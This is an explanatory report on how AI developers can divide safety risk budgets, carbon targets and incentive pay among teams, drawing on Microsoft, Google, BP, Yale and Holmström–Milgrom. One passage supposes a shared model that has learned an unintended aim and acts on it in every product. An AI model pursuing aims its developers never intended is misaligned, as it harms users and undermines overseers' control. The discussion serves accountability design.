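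*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to translate a numerical risk limit into thresholds that engineers can measure. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity per year. It then sets paired thresholds for a key risk indicator, which measures danger (for example, through a model's score on hacking tasks), and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, or development stops.

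In one fictional example, a model that scored 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, would require a certain level of security to keep the risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Linking capabilities to risk in this way is still difficult.

Campos and colleagues also call the tolerance a risk "budget". They divide it among capabilities rather than teams, so a company that wants better coding models might accept a larger share of its total risk from cyberattacks. The shares depend partly on expected benefits and business strategy. This is realistic, but it allows more risk from a capability because that capability is commercially important. The framework separately assigns each risk an owner in a register. A company could give each owner a share of the budget, though many capabilities would still involve several teams.

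Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide risk in a way that more closely matches the boundaries between teams. They define risk as expected harm, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. They divide the total among datasets, hardware and models, which correspond loosely to the work of pre-training, infrastructure and post-training. Their system estimates each part's contribution from the behaviour of the running AI and adjusts how the AI uses its components.

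The paper presents the division as an accounting device. It doesn't claim that the three parts cause harm independently or that behaviour alone can show which part was at fault. The chosen rating method determines how interactions between the parts are split among the three shares. The basic version has no separate share for outside tools, human oversight or the setting in which people use the system, although a developer could add them. File upload, for example, would have no share of its own, so the poison recipe on page 40 would be counted against another team.

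*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also uses expected harm as its unit, and looks for limits on misuse that could apply across developers. Its method starts with specific scenarios, separates the harm people could do without AI from the harm AI adds, and links test scores to that added harm. For biological weapons, it finds the evidence too weak to support a numerical limit. A company that wanted to divide such a limit among its teams would therefore have no known total to divide.

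### Which targets to divide

The sorting below is a judgement based on these methods. How well a target divides depends mainly on whether the company can count failures and trace each one to a team. Emissions meet both conditions unusually well because tonnes from different divisions can be added together.

| Safety target | Divides among teams? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix a security flaw | Well | Most flaws belong to one team's system, and both dates are on record |
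| Logging coverage | Well, for separate events | Each team can count the events its system failed to record |
| Harmful-answer rate per product | Well, with regular adjustment | Reviewers can sample each product, but the mix of products changes |
| Catastrophic misuse | Badly | Events are too rare to count, and several safeguards must fail together |
| Misaligned behaviour of a shared model | Badly | One flaw can affect every product that uses the model |

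A target for the time taken to fix flaws is the easiest to divide, because each team can adopt the company's target unchanged. If every team fixes 95% of its serious flaws within 7 days, the company does too, however many flaws each team has. Flaws that span two systems still need an owner, or the teams may spend the 7 days deciding who is responsible.

Logging works the same way unless an investigator needs to follow a request from start to finish. If a request passes through five systems that each record 99% of events, and the gaps are independent, only about 95% of requests leave a complete record. To get complete records for 99% of requests, each system must record about 99.8% of events.

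By contrast, the risk from a flaw in a shared model can't be divided among the teams that use it. Suppose five product teams use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it has learned to pursue an aim its developers never intended and will act on that aim in any product. Giving each team 0.2% would make no sense, because if the model has the flaw, all five products have it, so each team faces the whole 1%. The team that trains the model has to answer for the flaw. A product team can answer for what the model is able to do in its product, such as sending email or running code, and for how fast it can withdraw those permissions.

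Catastrophic misuse needs a similar arrangement. The company can make one senior owner accountable for the overall limit and divide the work of staying within it among teams. The teams would keep their existing targets, such as the infrastructure team's target for running the filter. The senior owner would also be accountable for the test of all the safeguards together and for the interfaces that no team covers.

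## Carbon budgets and charges for individual divisions

Emissions are the easiest company-wide target to divide among teams because the teams' emissions sum to the company's total, which isn't true of risks with a shared cause. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally whether it comes from a data centre in Dublin or a flight to Tokyo, and companies convert other greenhouse gases into the same unit. A company can also meter its electricity and put a price on each tonne.

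The sum of the divisions' emissions is correct only if each tonne is assigned to exactly one division. If the infrastructure team and the product team that uses a server both count its emissions, the total is too high.

Companies report emissions in three "scopes". Scope 1 covers the fuel they burn and the gases they leak. Scope 2 covers the electricity, heat and cooling they buy. Scope 3 covers nearly everything else, including business travel, chip manufacturing and the concrete in a new data centre.

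Scope 3 emissions are much harder to measure. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Google's parent company, Alphabet, describes how Alphabet calculated its 2025 figures. Alphabet used data from suppliers and other partners to calculate about 2% of its emissions from purchased goods and services, and about 7% of those from capital goods such as servers and buildings. It estimated much of the rest by using models of typical products or by multiplying spending by an average emission factor.

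The spending method can penalise a division for buying cleaner materials. If a division spends $10 million on steel and the factor is 0.5 kg of carbon dioxide per dollar, its account shows 5,000 tonnes. If it switches to cleaner steel that costs 10% more, its account rises to 5,500 tonnes, although its real emissions have fallen. A company that holds divisions accountable for suppliers' emissions therefore needs data from the suppliers, at least for the largest purchases.

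### Caps, charges and trading

A company can cap each division's emissions at a set number of tonnes per year. It can instead set an internal carbon charge, billing each division for every tonne it emits. Or it can combine caps with trading, so that a division below its cap can sell spare allowances to one above its cap.

In the invented company, the infrastructure division emits 100,000 tonnes a year. Replacing old servers would cut emissions by 10,000 tonnes for $300,000, or $30 a tonne. Replacing its diesel generators would cut them by 5,000 tonnes for $600,000, or $120 a tonne.

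| Tool | What the division does | Cut in its own emissions | What it spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 85,000 tonnes | Replaces the servers and the generators | 15,000 tonnes | $900,000 |
| Charge of $50 a tonne | Replaces the servers and pays for the remaining 90,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | $300,000, plus a charge of $4.5 million |
| Cap of 85,000 tonnes, with allowances trading at $70 | Replaces the servers and buys 5,000 allowances | 10,000 tonnes | $650,000 |

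Under the charge, replacing the servers costs $300,000 and reduces the division's bill by $500,000. Replacing the generators would cost $600,000 and save only $250,000, so the division pays the charge instead. Under trading, the division buys the 5,000 allowances from another division, which can cut its emissions for $40 a tonne. The company still cuts 15,000 tonnes, but it spends $500,000 instead of $900,000. The $350,000 for the allowances only moves from one division to the other.

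A cap limits a division's emissions whatever the cost of cutting them, while a charge sets a price per tonne and lets the division decide how much to emit. A charge has little effect if head office raises the division's budget to cover it, because managers then have no reason to replace anything that emits carbon.

### Yale's trial of a carbon charge

Yale University ran a pilot in 2015–16 to test whether such a charge changes behaviour. It began with 20 buildings, including classrooms, laboratories, offices and residential colleges. Gillingham, Carattini and Esty drew on the pilot in *Lessons from first campus carbon-pricing scheme* (2017).

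Yale compared several schemes. In one, according to Building Design+Construction's *Yale launches carbon charge pilot program with 20 ‘living laboratories’*, building managers received detailed reports on their energy use and were told what they would have owed, but paid nothing. The notional price was the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the damage done by one more tonne. Because a bill also gives managers information, this scheme helps separate the effect of the charge from the effect of the information. If charged buildings cut their energy use more than these buildings did, the charge probably caused the extra reduction.

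Esty told the Yale Daily News that the results were strong and robust, and showed that "when people have to pay for a harm, they work to reduce it". He was not a neutral observer, because a campus event he hosted with the economist William Nordhaus in 2014 inspired the students who proposed the charge, according to the newspaper's feature *The University Model*.

Twenty buildings is also a small sample. Suppose a trial compares ten charged buildings with ten uncharged ones, and each building's energy use varies by about 10% from year to year for unrelated reasons, such as a new laboratory or a cold winter. The measured difference between the groups could be wrong by about 9 percentage points in either direction, at the usual 95% confidence level, so a real cut of 5% would be hard to tell from no cut. Splitting the buildings among several schemes makes it even harder to tell which scheme works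 best.

Yale was persuaded to go further, and in July 2017 it began applying a carbon charge to more than 250 buildings responsible for nearly 70% of campus emissions, according to the Green Fiscal Policy Network's *Yale launches carbon charge for campus buildings and departments* (2017).

The pilot supports the claim that a charge can make the people who run a building use less energy. This finding applies best to an AI developer's offices and to the running of its existing data centres. It is less relevant to a product whose use doubles in a year, because Yale's departments were not trying to attract as many users as possible.

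### BP's internal market

The oil company BP tried emissions trading on a much larger scale. Its chief executive, John Browne, planned to measure emissions first, then test trading at 10 business units, and then set limits, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *British Petroleum announces plan*. The pilot ran from 1998 to the end of 1999 and grew to 12 units. BP opened the full market in January 2000, and its units traded more than 1.5 million tons in the first year, as Morgheim reported in a conference abstract.

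Participation was mandatory, and by 2001 the scheme covered 112 business units. According to the trade magazine Environmental Finance, the target was 2% below the previous year's emissions, as part of an overall goal of 10% below 1990 levels by 2010. BP reached the overall goal by the end of 2001 and wound the market down.

BP cut its emissions by more than 10% between 1998 and 2001, and many people credited the market in which its business units traded emissions permits. Victor and House (2006), in *BP's emissions trading system*, tested that belief by interviewing key managers, and traders in several important business units. They confirmed the cut but found that no money changed hands when units traded permits.

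This makes it hard to attribute much of the emissions cuts to the trading. In a real market, a unit that exceeds its cap loses money and a unit that stays below it earns some, but BP's permits were closer to bookkeeping entries. The mandatory targets and the new measurements are at least as likely to have caused the cuts, since a manager who sees for the first time how much gas a site leaks may find that fixing the leak pays for itself. The market may have helped by giving managers a reason to look. It isn't possible to estimate from interviews how much each cause contributed, and BP had no comparable group of units outside the scheme.

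BP cut emissions by much more than its yearly target required, since three years of 2% cuts would have lowered them by about 6%. Permits may therefore have been plentiful, in which case their price would have been a weak incentive even if units had paid it.

Setting each cap from the previous year's emissions also gives a manager who expects to be in the job for several years a reason to save the easy cuts for later. If BP applied the 2% rule unit by unit, a unit emitting 100,000 tonnes would have had a cap of 98,000. Cutting to 90,000 would have given it 8,000 spare permits but lowered its cap the next year to 88,200, compared with 96,040 if it had stopped at 98,000. An AI developer can avoid this by fixing the caps for several years in advance.

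### Microsoft's carbon fee

Since 2012, Microsoft has charged its business groups for their emissions and spent the money on climate measures such as renewable energy, efficiency projects and offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere. In 2019 it raised the fee to $15 a tonne, almost double the earlier rate, according to Trellis' *Microsoft doubles carbon fee*.

In January 2021 Microsoft extended the fee to scope 3, so a business group now also pays for emissions from its suppliers. Each group has a scorecard, and Microsoft reviews progress twice a year. In 2022 the company redesigned the fee to "better match the underlying cost of carbon abatement", and that July raised the charge on business travel from $15 to $100 a tonne, as Business Traveller's *Microsoft takes bold steps to reduce business travel impact* (2022) reported. Microsoft (2022) planned to keep raising the fee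 every year until its 2030 financial year.

Besides charging the fee, Microsoft announced annual carbon intensity targets for each business group in its 2022 update, alongside a cap on the whole company's emissions. These targets limit emissions per unit of business activity. Microsoft also promised to bring the results to its senior leadership team. This is the most complete arrangement that a large AI developer has described publicly, because each division pays for its emissions and has a target, and senior leaders see the results and can ask about a missed target.

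The price is low, however. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) reports total emissions of 21.1 million tonnes for the financial year that ended in June 2025. A charge of $15 a tonne on all of them would come to about $317 million, or 0.11% of that year's revenue, and a charge of $100 a tonne would come to $2.1 billion, or 0.75%. These figures show the scale rather than the actual bill, since the rates have changed since 2022. A business group that expects a new AI service to double its sales is unlikely to hold back over a cost of this size.

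The $100 rate also covered only a small share of Microsoft's emissions, since travel accounts for about 1% of the total and capital goods for more than 40%. The rate's effect on travel is hard to isolate because people were flying more again after the pandemic. Travel emissions rose from 149,000 tonnes in the first year of the higher charge to 276,000 two years later. The money from the charge had a clearer effect on what Microsoft bought. In the latest year, certificates for sustainable aviation fuel lowered the reported travel figure from 276,000 to 202,000 tonnes.

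Microsoft's *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) still included the fee in its description of the company's strategy. The main text of Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) doesn't mention it. Microsoft may well still collect the fee, but outsiders can no longer tell what a business group pays per tonne.

Google's published figures show even less about its divisions. The schedules that Ernst & Young reviewed split Alphabet's emissions by region and by gas. They combine emissions from capital goods with those from the use of sold products, on grounds of business confidentiality. Readers therefore can't isolate the emissions from building servers and data centres, or tell whether Search, Cloud or the AI researchers caused them.

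### Emissions against the 2030 targets

Microsoft intends to be carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon than it emits. Its emissions rose 25% in the latest financial year. Microsoft attributes the rise mainly to new data centres and its decision to stop using one kind of renewable energy certificate.

Because the target is a net figure, Microsoft can move towards it by paying others to remove carbon from the air, for example by planting forests. In 2025 it contracted for more than 45 million tonnes of removal over three decades. If delivered evenly, that is about 1.5 million tonnes a year, against emissions of about 21 million. Its purchases in 2026 up to mid-July were about 80% lower than in the same period of 2025, according to BloombergNEF calculations quoted in *Microsoft Cuts Carbon Removal Buying by 80%* (2026). In April 2026 the chief sustainability officer, Melanie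 Nakagawa, told Bloomberg that the programme had not ended (*Microsoft Rejects Speculation It's Axing Its Carbon Business*, 2026). Changemakr Asia's *The math behind Microsoft's plan to pause carbon removal purchases* suggests that the company may already hold enough credits to be carbon negative in 2030 and for a few years afterwards, depending on how fast its data-centre emissions grow.

Google has an "intentionally aspirational" pledge to halve its operational emissions and some of its supply-chain emissions between 2019 and 2030. Those emissions have instead risen by more than 80%, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026). *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026) quotes Google's chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt, as saying the company is building AI infrastructure faster than the grid is decarbonising.

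Amazon also reported a large increase in emissions for 2025. Before the 2026 reports came out, Quartz's *Microsoft pauses carbon credit buying* reported that Amazon's emissions had risen 33% and Meta's more than 60% since the companies set their climate goals around 2020. These company-wide totals can't show which division caused the growth or whether anyone inside was held accountable for it.

### Meeting a target while emissions rise

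A company can meet an intensity target while its total emissions grow with the business. A limit on harmful answers per 100,000 conversations has the same weakness. Microsoft's figures show how far emissions intensity and total emissions can diverge.

| Microsoft measure | Starting figure | Year to June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions per $1 million of revenue | 91.3 tonnes (2020) | 75.0 tonnes | −18% |
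| Total emissions | 13.1 million tonnes (2020) | 21.1 million tonnes | +62% |
| Water used per unit of electricity in its own data centres | 2022 baseline | 0.27 litres per kWh | −25% |
| Total water withdrawn | 8.7 billion litres (2022) | 13.3 billion litres | +53% |

Microsoft's revenue nearly doubled over the five years, so its emissions per dollar of revenue had to fall by 49% to keep total emissions level, but they fell by 18%. The water measure is on course to meet its target of a 40% improvement by 2030, although Microsoft takes 50% more water than it did in 2022. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's data centres are also becoming more efficient, but its AI infrastructure is growing faster than their efficiency is improving.

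Intensity targets are still useful for a division that doesn't decide how fast the business grows. Engineers who design a cooling system can reduce the water it needs per unit of electricity, but they can't decide how many data centres the company builds. It is a mistake, though, to give every division an intensity target without making anyone responsible for the total.

Renewable energy certificates create a second gap. Companies calculate their electricity emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method reflects what the company has bought, so a company can count electricity as clean if it holds a certificate showing that someone generated the same amount from a renewable source. Some companies buy certificates from existing wind farms without buying the electricity itself, which may add no clean power to the grid. Microsoft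 stopped using these "unbundled" certificates in early 2025.

| Microsoft's scope 2 emissions, million tonnes | Year to June 2023 | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 8.08 | 9.96 | 12.03 |
| Market-based | 0.39 | 0.26 | 2.71 |

A power-buying team with a market-based target would have looked excellent in 2024, when market-based emissions fell by a third, even though location-based emissions rose by 23%. A year later it would have looked ten times worse, largely because the company had adopted a stricter policy that is probably better for the climate. In North America alone, Microsoft's electricity produced 6.3 million tonnes of emissions on the location-based measure but only 1,232 tonnes on the market-based one.

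A company can meet a target of 100% renewable electricity and still report emissions from the electricity it uses. Microsoft and Alphabet both say they reached 100%, yet each reports more than 2.7 million tonnes of market-based scope 2 emissions. Alphabet divides its renewable electricity for the year by its worldwide electricity consumption, so a surplus in one place or season can offset a shortage in another. Renewable electricity purchases removed 16% of Alphabet's location-based emissions in the Asia-Pacific region, compared with 93% in North America.

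ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* (2026) describes Google's stricter goal, which is also to run on carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030. Under this goal, solar power at noon could not offset coal power at midnight. According to Computer Weekly, the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, accuses Google of using its reports to mislead the public about its progress. Google disputes this.

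Targets should take some account of power purchases, because a long-term contract can give a developer the finance to build a new wind farm. Under a location-based target, the buying team would get almost no credit for signing such a contract. A company should therefore set that team a market-based target that counts only new clean power, and publish the location-based figure next to it.

### Who should answer for a data centre's emissions

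The emissions from a data centre's electricity equal the amount of computing, multiplied by the electricity per unit of computing and the emissions per unit of electricity. Different teams at an AI developer control these quantities. Product teams decide which features to offer and how hard to promote them. The team that trains a model largely determines how much computing each answer needs. The infrastructure team chooses the hardware and the sites, and buys the power.

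Charging only the infrastructure team is simple, because it has the meters and pays the electricity bill. But then a product team can add an AI summary to every search without being charged for the electricity. Charging each team for the electricity it uses seems fairer, but it can discourage a team from making a change that helps the whole company.

Suppose training a model takes 20,000 MWh and answering users' questions takes 100,000 MWh a year, and each MWh causes 0.4 tonnes of emissions. The total is 48,000 tonnes. If the training team trained a smaller model for longer, training would take 10,000 MWh more, but each answer would take 30% less electricity, and total emissions would fall to 40,000 tonnes. If each team were charged $50 a tonne for only its own emissions, however, the training team would refuse to make this change, because its bill would rise from $400,000 to $600,000 while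 the product team's fell from $2 million to $1.4 million.

It should therefore also have a target for the electricity each answer needs, measured before the model is released. Microsoft says its own research found that better models, serving software and hardware could together reduce the energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. The infrastructure team would share the target, since it controls the hardware.

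Cost accountants have a method for separating the remaining responsibilities. At the start of the year, the company fixes a standard rate, say 0.4 tonnes per MWh, and charges the teams that use computing at that rate regardless of changes in the grid. The infrastructure team is responsible for any difference between the standard and actual rates. Suppose the teams planned to use 120,000 MWh but use 150,000, while the infrastructure team lowers the rate to 0.36. Emissions are then 54,000 tonnes instead of the planned 48,000. The teams using computing are responsible for an extra 12,000 tonnes (30,000 × 0.4), and the infrastructure team gets credit for saving 6,000 (150,000 × 0.04), which together account for the net increase of 6,000 tonnes.

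This method leaves out emissions from construction. At Microsoft, capital goods caused 9 million tonnes of emissions in the latest year, compared with 2.7 million for purchased electricity on the market-based measure. Designers have some control over this, and Microsoft wants them to cut the carbon in each data-centre design by 30% from a baseline. But teams that reserve more chips than they need also add to construction. A company could spread the emissions from making a server over its working life and charge them to whichever team has reserved it, whether or not the team uses it. Idle capacity is a problem at this scale. Microsoft has found ways to save power on nearly 4 million servers while they are unallocated, and in one year it freed 690 megawatts of unused power capacity in existing data centres.

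Senior executives decide how many data centres to build, usually years before any team is charged for its emissions, so charges on teams do not determine that number. The executive who approves the spending should therefore be accountable for total emissions in tonnes. Anyone proposing a new data centre would then have to state its expected emissions and identify the part of the company-wide cap that covers them.

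## Tying pay and performance reviews to team targets

An executive can be formally accountable for a data centre's emissions and still lose nothing if those emissions double. Companies usually address this by making a bonus, raise or promotion depend on the result, but such rewards can backfire. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how paying people for one task can draw them away from another. Holmström had shown in 1982 why a reward shared by many people gives each of them little reason to work harder.

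### Rewarding growth and safety in one team

Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* concerns a worker who has one task the employer can measure well and another it can't. The invented company's product team is in this position because its dashboard counts new users every morning, but nobody can see directly how carefully the team thought about misuse before launching a feature.

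Suppose the team puts an amount of effort *g* into growth and *s* into safety. It earns *a* for each unit of growth effort and *b* for each unit of safety effort, where *b* includes pride in careful work as well as money. Effort also costs the team something, in tiredness and lost evenings, and work on one task makes further work on the other more of a strain. A simple formula with these properties is:

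cost = ½*g*² + ½*s*² + ½*gs*

The team adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns. For growth, this happens when *g* + ½*s* = *a*, and for safety, when *s* + ½*g* = *b*. Solving the two equations gives:

*g* = (4*a* − 2*b*)/3 and *s* = (4*b* − 2*a*)/3

If the company raises the reward for growth, the team puts less effort into safety even though the reward for safety hasn't changed, because the growth reward has a minus sign in the formula for safety effort. In the table, each unit of growth effort is worth 10 to the company and each unit of safety effort is worth 30. The values leave out pay, since the company can offset larger bonuses with lower salaries.

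| Reward for growth | Reward for safety | Growth effort | Safety effort | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 200 |
| 13 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 180 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 160 |
| 13 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 280 |

Over the first three rows, growth effort doubles, which would please a board that looked only at user numbers, but safety effort falls to zero and the company loses a fifth of the value. In the last row, the company raises both rewards and gets more of both kinds of effort.

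Raising the reward for safety is hard because the safety figure depends partly on luck. Even if the true rate of harmful answers stays at Priya Nair's limit for file upload, her four-week count typically varies by about 3 in either direction. If each harmful answer took $5,000 off her bonus, she would gain or lose around $14,000 by chance in an ordinary month. People who dislike that risk want higher pay to accept it, so companies tend to attach little money to results they measure badly.

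Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a company in this position should often pay less for the task it can measure well, too. If safety is essential but the company can't measure it at all, the best choice may be to pay the team a salary with no growth bonus. This conclusion depends on the two tasks competing for effort. When work on one helps the other, as when simpler code makes a product both faster and safer, a growth bonus can also improve safety.

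Their other remedy is to split the jobs, so that one team does the measurable work for a large bonus and another does the safety work for a salary. However, this would take responsibility for the safety risk away from people like Nair, who know the product best. If a company wants its head of product to own a safety risk, the theory suggests it should weaken her growth bonus.

### Sharing one bonus among many people

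A company could pay everyone for the company-wide result instead of rewarding teams separately, but Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) explains why this is difficult. A person puts in the right amount of effort only if she receives the whole benefit of a little more work, because she makes all of the extra effort herself. Giving each of a thousand people the whole benefit would require the company to pay out a thousand dollars for every dollar it gained. If it divides the gain among them instead, each gets a thousandth and does too little.

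Suppose the invented company has 1,000 employees and adds $2 million to a shared bonus pool for each point it cuts from the harm rate, say from 6 per 100,000 to 5. An infrastructure engineer could cut the rate by 0.1 with a month of tedious work on the filter. This would add $200,000 to the pool, and her equal share would be $200. In a company of 200,000 people, it would be $1. If only her team of 20 shared the money, she would get $10,000.

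Holmström proposed a theoretical solution to this problem. The company pays everyone a bonus if the group reaches its target and pays no bonuses if it misses, so one person's slacking can cost everyone the money. This works if effort alone determines the result. In a large company, where a new jailbreak can undo everyone's work, one engineer seldom determines whether the group reaches its target. If her month on the filter raised the chance of reaching the target by 2 percentage points, that work would increase her expected payout from a $10,000 bonus by $200, the same as her share of the pool.

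A bonus for a team's own figure is therefore strong enough to change what people do, but gives them no reason to care about problems between teams. In the carbon example, it would have rewarded the training team for rejecting the smaller model that saved everyone else electricity. A company-wide bonus rewards the right result but is too weak to change what most employees do. It suits the few senior people whose individual decisions can shift that result.

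### The intrusions at Microsoft

Microsoft has tied executives' pay and ordinary employees' reviews to security through its Secure Future Initiative. This is the fullest public example of the practice at an AI developer. The initiative concerns cybersecurity, not harmful answers or the behaviour of AI models. But security resembles AI safety in ways that matter for pay, because failures in both are rare, damaging and slow to appear.

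In 2023 Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to China, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the login tokens that let people into their email. The group read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. That November, a Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old test account that lacked a second login check, then read the email of Microsoft's senior leaders.

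The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyberattacks, reported in April 2024 that the Chinese intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It urged the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to publish a reform plan with deadlines and hold senior officers accountable for it, and suggested postponing new cloud features until security had improved substantially.

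One of the board's findings fits Holmström and Milgrom's model well. Microsoft used to replace its signing keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after the procedure caused a major outage. Outages are obvious, but an old key does no harm until somebody steals it. The findings don't show that pay influenced this decision, but a team that is held responsible for uptime and gets no credit for replacing keys has a strong incentive to stop replacing them.

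### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it the following May. The company announced in *Security above all else* that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against security plans and milestones. The senior leadership team would review progress every week and the board of directors every quarter.

Microsoft also created deputy chief information security officers to work alongside its engineering teams. By September 2024 it had appointed them for every engineering division and for its main security functions, according to its *Securing our future* (2024). They form a council that is accountable for the company's overall cyber risk. By April 2025 there were 14 of them, and all had listed and ranked the risks in their areas. By November 2025 Microsoft had added three more deputy functions, including one for suppliers.

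This is a serious attempt to give each division someone who watches its security, but it is less clear who is accountable for a missed target. Microsoft described the engineering teams and the deputies as "collectively responsible" for managing risks, and it put separate leaders in charge of six "pillars", or themes that span the divisions. An engineering chief, a deputy and a pillar leader could all be responsible for the same overdue repair. Microsoft earned the highest score for naming risk owners in its framework for AI models, but its security announcements don't show which of these people has final authority.

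Every Microsoft employee now has a security priority that counts in performance reviews. A review can reward work that metrics miss, such as talking a colleague out of a risky shortcut, and can influence individuals whom a company-wide bonus would hardly affect. But the manager who conducts the review also has a launch date to meet. Microsoft has not announced what share of an ordinary engineer's pay depends on the security priority, or how many people have lost money or a promotion over it.

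The May 2024 announcement listed 28 goals under the six pillars, and 18 of them aimed for 100%, such as protecting every user account with a phishing-resistant login. None had a deadline, although the review board had asked for a plan with dates. The goal for serious cloud flaws was only to reduce the time taken to fix them, with no number given. Most of the 28 goals were measurable, but without dates none was a safety target in the full sense.

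### Progress on the 28 objectives

Microsoft has published four progress reports since then, in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. The first described work under each pillar without counting finished objectives, and the later three sorted the objectives into categories. Microsoft reported all the figures itself.

| Report | Reached target | Nearing completion | Significant progress | Remaining |
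|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | None reported | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| November 2025 | None reported | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| July 2026 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 10, if the total was still 28 |

The first row comes from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) and the second from its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) gives the three categories in its summary but no total. On these counts, about one objective in nine had reached its target more than two and a half years after the initiative began. That isn't necessarily a poor result, because some of the objectives involve rebuilding systems that millions of customers use. But Microsoft itself decides which objectives have made "significant progress", and an outsider can't tell how much progress is needed to qualify.

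The individual figures in the reports are more informative once they are sorted by what they measure.

| What the figure measures | Examples |
|---|---|
| Work done | The equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers; 1.4 million unused apps removed; more than 350 new ways of detecting attacks |
| Coverage of a protection | 90% of identity tokens for Microsoft's own apps checked by one standard tool, up from 73%; phishing-resistant login for 99.97% of user and device pairs |
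| Speed of repair | 73% success in fixing cloud flaws within a shorter time limit |
| Harm | No figure in the announcements for successful intrusions, customers affected or time before detection |

The best-known figure is the 34,000 engineers. Microsoft later explained that this meant the equivalent of 34,000 people working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. Microsoft (2026) raised the number to 35,000 in a Portuguese press release that February. The figure measures how much work the company put in, so a company that needed twice as much work to achieve the same protection would report a more impressive number.

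Microsoft calls the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects that claim because Microsoft kept developing its main software, whereas it had to halt that work for its Trustworthy Computing campaign 22 years earlier. If product teams take on security work but keep their launch dates, they still have to divide the same people between the two, which is the problem the review board hoped to avoid by postponing features.

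The coverage figures are better evidence because attackers had exploited the lack of these protections. If the old test account had required a second login check, a guessed password would probably not have been enough for Midnight Blizzard. The token figures also allow a fair comparison over time because Microsoft described the same measure in September 2024 and April 2025.

Other measures change from one report to the next. For the automated pipelines that turn code into finished software, Microsoft reported that 85% used central templates in 2024, that 99.2% had a complete inventory in 2025, and that its default settings kept 83% away from unapproved sources of code in 2026. Each figure may be accurate, but they don't show whether the pipelines became safer. Phishing-resistant login covered 92% of employee productivity accounts in April 2025, while the 99.97% in Microsoft's *Securing our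 future* (2026) refers to pairs of users and devices instead of accounts.

If Microsoft had 500,000 such pairs, 99.97% coverage would still leave 150 without the protection, and Midnight Blizzard got in through a single account. A percentage is a good way to manage the work of closing these gaps, but attackers look for any that remain.

The repair figure comes closest to a target that divides well among teams. It implies that Microsoft missed its time limit for roughly a quarter of cloud flaws, though the announcement doesn't give the limit. Microsoft had also greatly expanded the range of flaws the programme covered, so the rate could have fallen even as the teams improved. The July 2026 announcement instead highlights totals of more than 550,000 serious flaws fixed in open-source software and about 3 million a month patched in containers, the packages in which much cloud software runs.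 Without knowing how many flaws remain open or how old they are, readers can't tell from these totals whether the backlog shrank.

### How much pay was at stake

The public learned of both intrusions and the review board's criticism during Microsoft's financial year to June 2024. The bonus formula for that year had no separate category for security, according to the company's proxy statement, which discloses top executives' pay to shareholders. The directors scored Nadella's operational performance at 151.67% of target, which, with strong financial results, entitled him to a bonus of $10.66 million.

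According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, Nadella asked the board to reduce his pay as a sign of his personal accountability for security, and it cut his bonus to $5.2 million. The other four executives whose pay the company disclosed received their bonuses in full. So the bonus formula had indicated no overall failure in a year of exceptional public criticism, and the only cut among the five was made at Nadella's request.

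For the following year, Microsoft added a security category worth 10% of Nadella's bonus. The table shows what he would have earned if he had hit every target exactly, based on the weights in Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025).

| Part of Nadella's target pay, year to June 2025 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | 4% |
| Bonus for revenue and operating income | $5.25 million | 9% |
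| Bonus for security | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Bonus for products, customers and culture | $1.5 million | 2.5% |
| Shares for growth in Azure and similar cloud revenue | $17.5 million | 29% |
| Shares for other revenue growth | $32.5 million | 54% |

Growth in Azure (Microsoft's cloud computing business) and similar services was worth about 23 times as much to Nadella as security. Shareholder returns then raise or lower the number of shares he receives, so a disastrous breach could in principle reduce his pay even though the formula lacked a penalty for one. But Microsoft's shares returned 32% in the year of the review board's report, so he wasn't penalized that way either.

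The directors scored Nadella at 140% for security, which earned him $1.05 million of his bonus. A score of zero would have cost him about 1% of his total pay, which exceeded $96 million that year, according to GeekWire's *Satya Nadella’s pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025). The cut he requested in 2024 was about five times as large, at $5.46 million. Microsoft made the consequence more regular but much smaller when it added security to the bonus formula.

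The addition didn't change his overall operational score either. The three categories averaged 151.67% in both 2024 and 2025. This may be a coincidence, and 140% was the lowest of the three scores, but the unchanged average hardly suggests that the new category made the assessment stricter.

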